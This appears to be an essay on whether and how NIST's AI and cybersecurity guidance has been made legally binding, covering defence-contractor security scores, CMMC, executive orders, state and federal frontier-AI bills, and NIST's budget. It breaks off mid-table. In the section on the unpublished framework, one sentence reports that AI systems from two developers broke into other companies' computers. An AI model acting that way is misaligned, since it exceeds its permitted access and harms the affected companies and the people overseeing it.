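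The points are expert judgements about importance and do not measure the chance of a break-in, so a company with 105 could still have its drawings stolen. Two competent assessors who visited Cedar should still arrive at nearly the same number, but nobody could promise similar agreement between two assessors applying the AI RMF to Birch.

The method also assigns each assessment a confidence level. A company's self-assessment is rated "Low" because the company produced the score. Government staff carry out the "Medium" and "High" assessments, and a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give them access to facilities, systems and personnel.

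From November 2020, contractors that had to meet SP 800-171 needed a recent compliance score in a federal database to win new work. Recording the score also made false promises of compliance easier to prove. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the entry until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money.

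### Certification, and the pause of 2026

Prosecutors can pursue only a few contractors, usually years after the violation. The department therefore wanted independent assessors to check companies before they won contracts, and began the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2019. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, implementation was largely on hold from 2022 through much of 2024 while officials finished the regulations. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Wider certification by outside assessors was due a year later.

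On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The security requirements still apply. *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that only the outside audits and certification stopped. The department now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

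There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100 assessment organisations and that experts thought the programme needed thousands. Cost and the number of assessors should be smaller obstacles for a frontier AI standard, because it would cover a handful of large developers instead of tens of thousands of suppliers. Finding people who can test a frontier model well and do not work for its developer might be harder.

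The self-assessments look no more reliable than they did in 2019. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores, although those scores had reached a record high.

The department asked industry for comments on the programme. At a conference covered in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said more than half the respondents supported a pause and some reform. She also argued that a check at one point in time does not make a company secure, because threats keep changing. That argument is even stronger for AI models, because developers update them often and users keep finding new ways to misuse them.

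The comments cast some doubt on the official reason for the pause. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, describes internal summaries, obtained by Federal News Network, of 997 responses. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licences, specialised systems and paperwork, and only some mentioned the assessors' fees. Much of this is the cost of meeting SP 800-171 itself, which contractors had promised to do years earlier. Outside certification may therefore have been unpopular partly because it would have exposed how many contractors had not met the standard.

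A task force has since suggested several changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists a narrower restart of the second phase among the options, but the department had approved none of them by the end of October. More than 11 years after NIST published SP 800-171, the department still relies mostly on scores that count as "Low" confidence under its own method.

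### When NIST changes the text

NIST revises its documents, which complicates making them binding. If a law requires companies to follow "the current version" of a NIST guideline, NIST staff can change those companies' legal duties by publishing a new edition, without a vote in the legislature or the public process that a regulator must follow to change a rule. Courts in some states treat this as handing lawmaking power to an outside body. Companies can also reasonably object that their duties are no longer the ones they agreed to.

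The usual remedy is to cite a dated version, as federal regulations must. When an agency incorporates a publication by reference, only the edition it names becomes law, and later editions apply only if the agency amends its rule. The drawback is that the law can become outdated. The drug agency's 2010 rule cites a December 2008 draft of the authentication guideline, which NIST has since replaced several times.

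Executive Order 13800 could safely cover "any successor document" because the president was instructing subordinate federal agencies and could withdraw the instruction at any time. Ohio's compromise for companies gives them one year to conform to the new version when NIST revises a listed framework, if they want to keep their defence.

The defence clause originally fell somewhere in between. It bound each contractor to the version of SP 800-171 in effect when the government invited bids, so the duty could change from one contract to the next. Once NIST published Revision 3, new contracts would have required it immediately, although the scoring method and the planned certification programme both used Revision 2. In May 2024, days before Revision 3 came out, the department changed the clause to name Revision 2, as ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber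 Incident Reporting* records. Moving to Revision 3 is another of the task force's options.

In Revision 3, NIST also left blanks for some values, such as the number of failed login attempts before an account locks, and the agency that imposes the text can fill them in. The Department of Defense published its values for these blanks in April 2025. This approach would suit frontier AI because NIST could write a test of biological uplift and leave a legislature or regulator to set the limit.

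### What frontier AI lacked

SP 800-171 had a stable subject, since contractors in 2026 need to control logins and encrypt files for much the same reasons as in 2015. Frontier models changed far more between 2023 and 2026, and a test that was hard for one generation could be trivial for the next.

Its controls were also well established. According to the eCFR, the basic requirements come from FIPS 200, which dates from March 2006. NIST took most of the others from a catalogue of security controls that agencies had used for about a decade. In 2024, NIST had no comparable set of tested methods for frontier models.

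The Department of Defense could enforce the clause because a supplier that refused it could lose its contracts. No federal body had similar power over the public release of a frontier model. The government could set conditions for models it bought, but a developer with enough private customers could turn down the sale.

The assessment procedure for SP 800-171 came out three years after the document itself, and the Defense Department's current scoring method came out after five, even though the subject was familiar. By contrast, Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to produce its guidelines on AI.

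Not all of this applied to every part of frontier safety, even in 2024. Protecting a model's weights from theft is largely ordinary computer security, and a legislature could have adapted much of SP 800-171. The legislature would have had to add protections against foreign intelligence services, but it could have started with a fixed list of requirements, a way to check them and a score.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to write standards for, but the obstacles may be temporary. Methods improve with work, and a single statute could create an enforcer. A standard can also focus on the harm instead of the model, which may give it a more stable subject. For example, the laboratory skills an amateur needs to make a pathogen change more slowly than AI does, so a good test of whether a model provides them could last for several generations of models.

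## Attempts to attach legal duties to NIST's AI guidance

Executive Order 14110 attached a legal duty to NIST's red-teaming guidelines before NIST had written them. Congress, the White House and several states have since tried other ways to make organizations follow NIST's AI guidance. A few became law, but none of those laws requires a frontier developer to keep a model's dangerous abilities below a set limit.

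### The reporting duty of 2023

NIST had no power to demand test results from developers, so section 4.2(a) of the order relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies and makes wilful refusal a crime.

Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to make companies report regularly if they were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The reports had to cover:

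- the company's current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the model's results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", and what the company had done to make the model safer

Commerce was supposed to decide which models were covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity, or about 29 days at 40 percent.

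A computing threshold is a crude guide to danger, but it makes who is covered far clearer than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does. A developer can work out in advance how much computing a training run will use, but cannot be sure what the model will be able to do.

The order required developers only to report to the government. Birch, the hypothetical developer whose model raised amateurs' success at weapons-related tasks by 15 percentage points, would have had to send that result to the Department of Commerce, and lying about it would have been an offence. Birch could then have released the model the same day, because the order set no passing score and did not require developers to get permission or wait for a reply.

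It is less clear whether the order required companies to run the tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had done no testing therefore had nothing to report. The clause about NIST's guidance omits the words "that the company has conducted". A lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate and that companies would have had to run the tests NIST described once the guidance was finished. A company's lawyer would reply that an order meant to require testing would be unlikely to do so through a reporting requirement.

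Nobody had to settle the argument, because NIST's misuse guideline was still a draft when the order ended. As a result, the one clause that would have given NIST's red-teaming guidance legal force for private frontier developers never took full effect. If it had, NIST could have changed companies' reporting duties by revising a guideline.

The interim duty had some effect. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The public learned little from the reports because the Act generally keeps such information confidential.

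Critics objected that the Defense Production Act was a poor basis for overseeing commercial software. The objection is stronger against controls on releasing models than against a demand for information, which the Act expressly allows. Still, the next president can easily drop a policy that relies on an old statute for a new purpose.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published a proposed rule that would turn the interim duty into a permanent regulation. The public had 30 days to comment.

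A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training, security and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Companies with large computing clusters would have had similar duties. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

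The rule was workable for collecting information because an official could see whether a company had crossed the threshold and whether it had answered on time. But it did not require any particular test result, and the bureau would not have run its own tests to check the companies' results.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later administration could propose a similar rule.

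### Power companies and federal agencies

Section 4.3 of the order, on critical infrastructure, came closer to making the AI RMF itself compulsory. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the framework "as appropriate" into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The president's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget then had 240 days to coordinate work by agencies on mandating the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, through regulation or other action. The order only encouraged independent regulators to consider doing the same.

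The Department of Homeland Security published its guidelines in April 2024, organised around the AI RMF's four functions. The 240-day period expired on 25 December, less than four weeks before the order ended, and no general mandate had followed.

A mandate would have bound companies that run power grids or water systems, and it could have affected the AI developers that supply them. The AI RMF's text alone would not have been enough, because a power company, like Birch, can meet the framework's outcomes by writing down a generous risk tolerance. Regulators could have solved this by setting the tolerance themselves. Many already had the expertise to say how often a grid may fail, but they had no similar experience with biological uplift.

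The White House went further with the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-24-10, with minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order had asked for these practices to be derived partly from the AI RMF. Agencies had to assess the impact of such systems, test them in realistic conditions, have them independently evaluated, and monitor them in use. From December 2024 an agency had to stop using any system that fell short, unless the agency had an extension or a waiver.

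Unlike the AI RMF, the memorandum did not let agencies freely choose which practices to follow. The White House could impose this restriction because agencies answer to it. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept its basic approach, requiring agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI and stop using systems that don't meet them.

These rules affect a frontier developer only as a supplier. An agency that buys Birch's model to sort benefit claims must check whether it sorts them fairly and accurately, but has no reason to test whether the model would help someone else make a weapon.

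### Two Senate bills of November 2023

In the weeks after the order, senators introduced two bills that would have attached legal duties to NIST's work. Republican Jerry Moran and Democrat Mark Warner proposed the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act.

| Question | Moran-Warner bill | Thune-Klobuchar bill |
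|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | NIST writes guidance on using the AI RMF, and budget and procurement officials turn it into requirements | NIST does research and recommends safeguards for agencies, and the Department of Commerce sets testing standards for the riskiest uses |
| Who is bound? | Federal agencies, and their AI suppliers through contracts | Companies that use AI for important decisions, with heavier duties for the riskiest uses |
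| Who enforces? | The White House budget office and the agencies that sign the contracts | The Department of Commerce, with civil penalties |

The Moran-Warner bill took the same route that made SP 800-171, NIST's security requirements for contractors, binding. That route worked only once there were fixed requirements, a way to check each one, and a score. A contract that only required Birch to follow the AI RMF would have had none of these.

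The Thune-Klobuchar bill was more ambitious and set requirements according to how AI was used. Companies that used AI in decisions about housing, jobs or credit, for example, would have had to file reports on how they designed and tested it. Companies that used it for "critical-impact" purposes, such as running critical infrastructure, would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with Commerce's standards. An advisory committee would have helped the department decide what to certify and how.

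Unlike NIST's own documents, the bill had an enforcer with power over private companies. It was weak on frontier safety because it focused on how a system was used. A general-purpose chatbot might help an amateur with a pathogen even if nobody had deployed it for a critical purpose, so the strictest duties could have failed to cover Birch's release at all. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but neither bill reached a vote of the full Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

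### Colorado and Texas

States have done more than Congress to give NIST's AI documents legal effect. Colorado and Texas took the same approach to AI that Ohio took to cybersecurity, in which following a framework helps a company's legal defense.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The original version required companies deploying such systems to have a risk management programme, and named the AI RMF as one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. It also gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation through feedback, red-teaming or internal review and were otherwise following the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. Legislators later moved its starting date from February to June 2026 while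 they argued about rewriting it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as unlawfully discriminating against people or encouraging them to harm themselves. The attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law also protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through an internal review if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

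Substantial compliance with the profile is hard to define because NIST offers 212 suggested actions and tells companies to choose those that suit them. A company might follow NIST's advice perfectly by carrying out 20 well-chosen actions, or carry out 150 and still skip the few that mattered. NIST deliberately set no threshold for compliance, so a Texas court would have to set one.

Both states also referred to the latest version of NIST's document, so NIST can change the conditions of the defence by revising the text. This is particularly awkward for Colorado, because its law against discrimination relies on the AI RMF and the White House has told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The problem is smaller because companies can instead use an alternative such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

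Neither law would have stopped Birch. Colorado's was about discrimination, and the Texas bans depend on what a developer intends, and Birch never meant to help anyone make a weapon.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, specifically targets frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations from later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

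Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. These can include NIST's guidance, but the law doesn't require developers to follow any particular NIST document. The company must also describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

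Under this law, voluntary guidance becomes binding on a company that promises to follow it. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer with a 5-point limit, writes that it will hire an outside red team before every release, in line with NIST's misuse guideline. If Alder then skips the red team, it breaks the law. Birch could write a vaguer framework with a 30-point limit and would be bound only by that. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, although a weak public promise may embarrass them with customers, employees and journalists.

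However, unlike the AI RMF, SB 53 requires Birch to describe its thresholds publicly, though it can redact details for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Birch must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

A frontier safety bill also passed in Illinois shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

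### The order of June 2026

The second Trump administration initially had little interest in testing models before release, but changed its approach as the models became better at hacking. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its binding parts apply to federal agencies, which were given, for example, 30 days to act on the cyber defence of government systems. Developers have no legal duty to follow its section on frontier models.

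The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three officials the lead on frontier models: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the National Security Agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. NIST's director is one of the people they consult, through the Secretary of Commerce. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft did not mention the director in this role.

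The officials had 60 days to create a classified set of tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The section does not require tests of biological or chemical capabilities.

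Defense One reported that an earlier outline called for 90 days of access and that the White House shelved it two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. A month may be enough for automated hacking tests that are ready to run, but it is short for an uplift study, which requires recruiting volunteers and giving them time to work.

Defense One also describes the order as forbidding agencies to impose licences or preclearance on AI products. The text is narrower, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models should be read to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An agency cannot rely on that section to impose one, but Congress could still create a licence, and the section would not cancel any power an agency already had under another law.

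*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order's classified benchmarks and review period as substantial new institutions, even though the order is voluntary. This view has some merit. Once the government has testers, secure computers and a habit of receiving models early, Congress could make the process compulsory with a fairly short law. That law would build on the National Security Agency's tests, which outsiders could not read, rather than on a NIST standard.

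### The unpublished framework

The White House met its deadline of 1 August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials had settled the details of the hacking tests but did not immediately explain which metrics they would use or how they would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Constantin (2026) added in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

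Part of the White House's AI vetting plan leaked, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. This would spare small developers and researchers a review that few of them could afford, but a cheap model can still be harmful.

The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret do not justify hiding the whole framework. NIST publishes its encryption standards and its procedures for assessing contractors, so companies can read what they have to do. The government could likewise have published who is covered, what access it wants and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the questions. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished.

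### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports.

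Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a claim that it had deceived customers or investors, but the claim would arise under general law and depend on exactly what the company had promised.

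The outside auditor is the most useful part, because the AI RMF lets a company rely on its own employees instead. How much the auditor adds depends on what it has to check. If Birch's internal control forbids releasing models with an uplift above 30 points, an auditor can confirm that the control worked when Birch released a model with an uplift of 15. The Associated Press does not mention a common standard for the audits, and a suitable NIST text could have supplied one.

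Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Jia and Pascal are more convincing on enforcement, because several of the companies had already promised or begun some of the same measures, and the accord doesn't stop a company from dropping them under competitive pressure.

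The accord allows that it may, over time, "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

The most serious federal attempt to bind frontier developers was a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the discussion draft on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft is 269 pages long, and the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

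The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have written CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, into law. CAISI's standards would have stayed voluntary, but it would also have licensed the organisations that audit large frontier developers, as the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* explains. This would have been a change for CAISI, which had worked only by agreement, because developers would have had to hire an auditor it had approved. The Secretary of Commerce could also have issued rules on minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026).

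In exchange, the draft would have blocked for three years any state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would probably have blocked California's SB 53, replacing that law's duties on developers with its own.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill from the same project, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would also license the outside assessors.

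The duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test of size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the government, and hire an independent auditor every year |
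| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports on the company's safeguards at least every six months |

A developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue.

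NIST's guidance would matter in two places. A large developer's framework would have to explain how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry practices, a requirement similar to California's. The Under Secretary would also have to consider existing methods when setting minimum requirements for assessments. A good NIST protocol for measuring uplift could therefore become part of a federal rule, but the Under Secretary would decide whether to use it.

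The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, and Birch would pass it. The licensed assessor has the harder task of judging whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Under the June draft, licensed auditors would also have assessed whether developers reached acceptable levels. Under either text, someone outside Birch could tell the government that the company's 30-point limit is too high.

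The definition is still difficult to apply. Suppose two assessors agree that Birch's model brings benefits worth $200 million a year and that a successful biological attack would kill a million people. The first thinks the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 10,000, for an expected 100 deaths. At $10 million per life, close to the values federal agencies use, the expected loss is $1 billion, so Birch fails. The second puts the increase at 1 in a million, for one expected death and a loss of $10 million, so Birch passes. Both estimates are defensible because there are almost no past cases to check them against. A better uplift test would narrow the gap, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people would try.

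The computing threshold could also cause problems, because the Under Secretary may raise it by regulation but the bill gives no matching power to lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 4 × 10^24 after three years, and its developer would fall outside the law. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to follow the largest companies, but over time smaller developers become able to build models that pose a given danger, such as help with a known pathogen.

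The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

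## Money, buildings and staff

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 assigned NIST its AI tasks but could not fund them, because only Congress can give an agency money. Fiscal year 2024 had just begun, and Congress had not yet passed a budget for it. In March 2024, less than five months before most of the documents were due, Congress gave NIST less money than the year before. Elham Tabassi, who had led the work on the AI RMF, called the order's timetable an "almost impossible deadline".

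### The 2024 cut

NIST's budget fell 10 percent, from about $1.63 billion in fiscal 2023 to $1.46 billion in fiscal 2024. The 2024 budget included $303 million for projects in lawmakers' districts, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). NIST passes this earmarked money to outside bodies such as universities, but it has to run the grants and audit the projects. Thomas (2023) reported in *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* that NIST got no extra money for this work.

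The budget looks different without the earmarks. Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the following figures, here in millions of dollars:

| Part of the budget | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and standards work | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Support for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,232.5** | **1,157.0** | **1,498.5** |
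| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **1,498.5** |

Excluding earmarks, the cut was about 6 percent. Laboratory funding fell by less than 4 percent before inflation, while building funding fell by almost a third. The 2025 request would have given NIST's own programmes about 30 percent more, with most of the increase going to buildings. The total rose by only 2.6 percent because the request included no earmarks.

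These figures exclude the semiconductor subsidies that Congress approved in 2022, which could make NIST look much richer than it was. NIST was preparing to administer $50 billion of them for the Department of Commerce, Thomas reported. Most of that money was for companies that make chips or do research on them, and none of it was meant for testing chatbots. About $500 million was for NIST's own research on measuring semiconductors, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says*.

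### Ten million dollars for AI safety

In February 2024, six House members from both parties asked for an additional $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute. NIST would have used the money partly to hire experts in red-teaming and in testing what models can do, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

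NIST got the $10 million, but it was not new money. Szakal's presentation shows that NIST could move up to that amount out of its existing laboratory budget, which Congress had just cut. The institute's share was about 1.2 percent of the laboratory money, and all of it had to come from other research.

In May, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute. According to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024), Locascio said that without more money it would be "very, very tough" to keep writing guidelines and evaluating models.

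More money came in July from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Nihill and Alder (2024), in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, reported that the fund had awarded the Departments of Commerce and Energy a combined $13.8 million. The institute's share was a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). News of the award came on 23 July, three days before the order's deadline and too late to help with the July documents.

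NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested a further $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI. That is more than $1 million per position, far above the cost of employing someone, so much of the money was probably for testing equipment, computing and outside research. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union, supported the request, according to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo from an advocacy group. The Senate's appropriations committee agreed to fund NIST's whole request, while the House proposal was $83.5 million lower. Neither became law, and in March 2025 Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year largely by extending the previous year's spending, which normally leaves little room for new programmes.

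NIST also had AI expertise outside the institute, in its Information Technology Laboratory, one of its six laboratories. IFP estimated in 2026 that NIST's leaders could redirect about 70 percent of the agency's main research account. They could therefore have spent more on AI by spending less on fields such as cybersecurity or quantum computing. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that the House committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised the AI work but worried that new duties would draw attention away from NIST's core programmes.

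### The state of the buildings

In 2021, at Congress's request, NIST hired the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, to assess its two main campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. A committee of twelve held ten meetings, questioned staff and toured both sites. The National Academies published the committee's report, *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs*, in 2023.

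The Department of Commerce scores a building by comparing the cost of the repairs it needs with the cost of replacing it. For example, a laboratory that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 percent. Research buildings are supposed to score at least 90 percent and most others at least 80. The committee found that 63 percent of NIST's research buildings and 69 percent of its other buildings scored below these minimums.

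A leaking roof in Boulder put an electron microscope out of use for six months, and hidden corrosion later caused a fire that destroyed it. A replacement would cost about $2.5 million, a quarter of the AI Safety Institute's funding for a year. In another laboratory, static electricity from dry winter air ruined radiation sensors meant for national security work. Staff solved the problem with household humidifiers.

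Staff told the committee that such problems reduced their productivity by 10 to 40 percent, typically about 20 percent. These are estimates by people who wanted better laboratories, and nobody compared the output of similar teams in good and bad buildings. The committee also took the building scores from NIST's facilities office and endorsed that office's repair plan without examining alternatives. The broken equipment is harder to dispute, and it makes a substantial loss of productivity believable even if the exact percentage is doubtful.

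The repair plan called for $300 million to $400 million a year for construction and another $120 million to $150 million a year for maintenance, for about 12 years. That comes to between $5 billion and $6.6 billion. In fiscal 2024, NIST had $87.8 million for its buildings, about a fifth of the plan's yearly minimum of $420 million.

### Did the buildings hold back AI work?

In March 2024 the Washington Post connected NIST's decaying buildings with its work on AI safety, but the National Academies study offers little evidence of a direct link. Nearly all the laboratories on the committee's list of visits did physical science or engineering, such as fire research, X-ray spectroscopy and metals processing, and none had AI as its stated subject. Writing a guideline on red-teaming doesn't require the steady temperature and humidity that a physicist needs to measure a quantum state. Staff can do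 it in a much worse room or at home, and can run many tests on rented computers elsewhere.

Some of the faults could still have affected people who work on AI. Boulder lost power about once a month, and Nextgov reported that outages there caused data loss. The headquarters building in Gaithersburg, meant for about 500 people, flooded repeatedly. In February 2023 Locascio told NIST's advisers that it had been "basically shut down" since November and that she was "camping out in different places".

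The indirect effects were probably larger. The committee found that the buildings made it harder to attract and keep staff, and AI specialists had unusually good job options elsewhere. NIST also pays to run its buildings partly through an internal charge on research spending, so an AI project could help pay for humidity-controlled laboratories it never needed.

### How many specialists $10 million can support

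The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 and named its leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had worked on the executive order, became director, and Tabassi became chief technology officer, according to a news report copied on the Longterm Wiki. Five more people joined the leadership in April.

NIST had stopped hiring outside the institute. Locascio told the House committee in May that the 2024 budget had forced the agency to "stop hiring and filling gaps", and Taylor reported that it had reduced the number of students and postdoctoral researchers. These cuts could hurt the institute too, since a small new team relies on colleagues in NIST's laboratories.

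Federal pay was another difficulty. The ordinary federal pay scale in the Washington area topped out at about $195,000 in 2025. NIST can pay some senior scientists more under special rules, and IFP says it would need to do so for team leaders if the institute is to compete with industry. Other agencies wanted the same people, and Lawfare reported that a federal task force planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts from September 2024.

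A rough calculation gives a sense of how far $10 million goes. IFP puts the full cost of one specialist at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and a share of NIST's running costs. At that rate, $10 million supports 28 people, with nothing left for computing or outside help. Adding IFP's allowances for those gives this illustrative cost per person:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and a share of running costs | $350,000 |
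| Other overheads, at 10 percent | $35,000 |
| Contracts and grants, at 10 percent of the $385,000 so far | $38,500 |
| Computing, at 8 percent of the same $385,000 | $30,800 |
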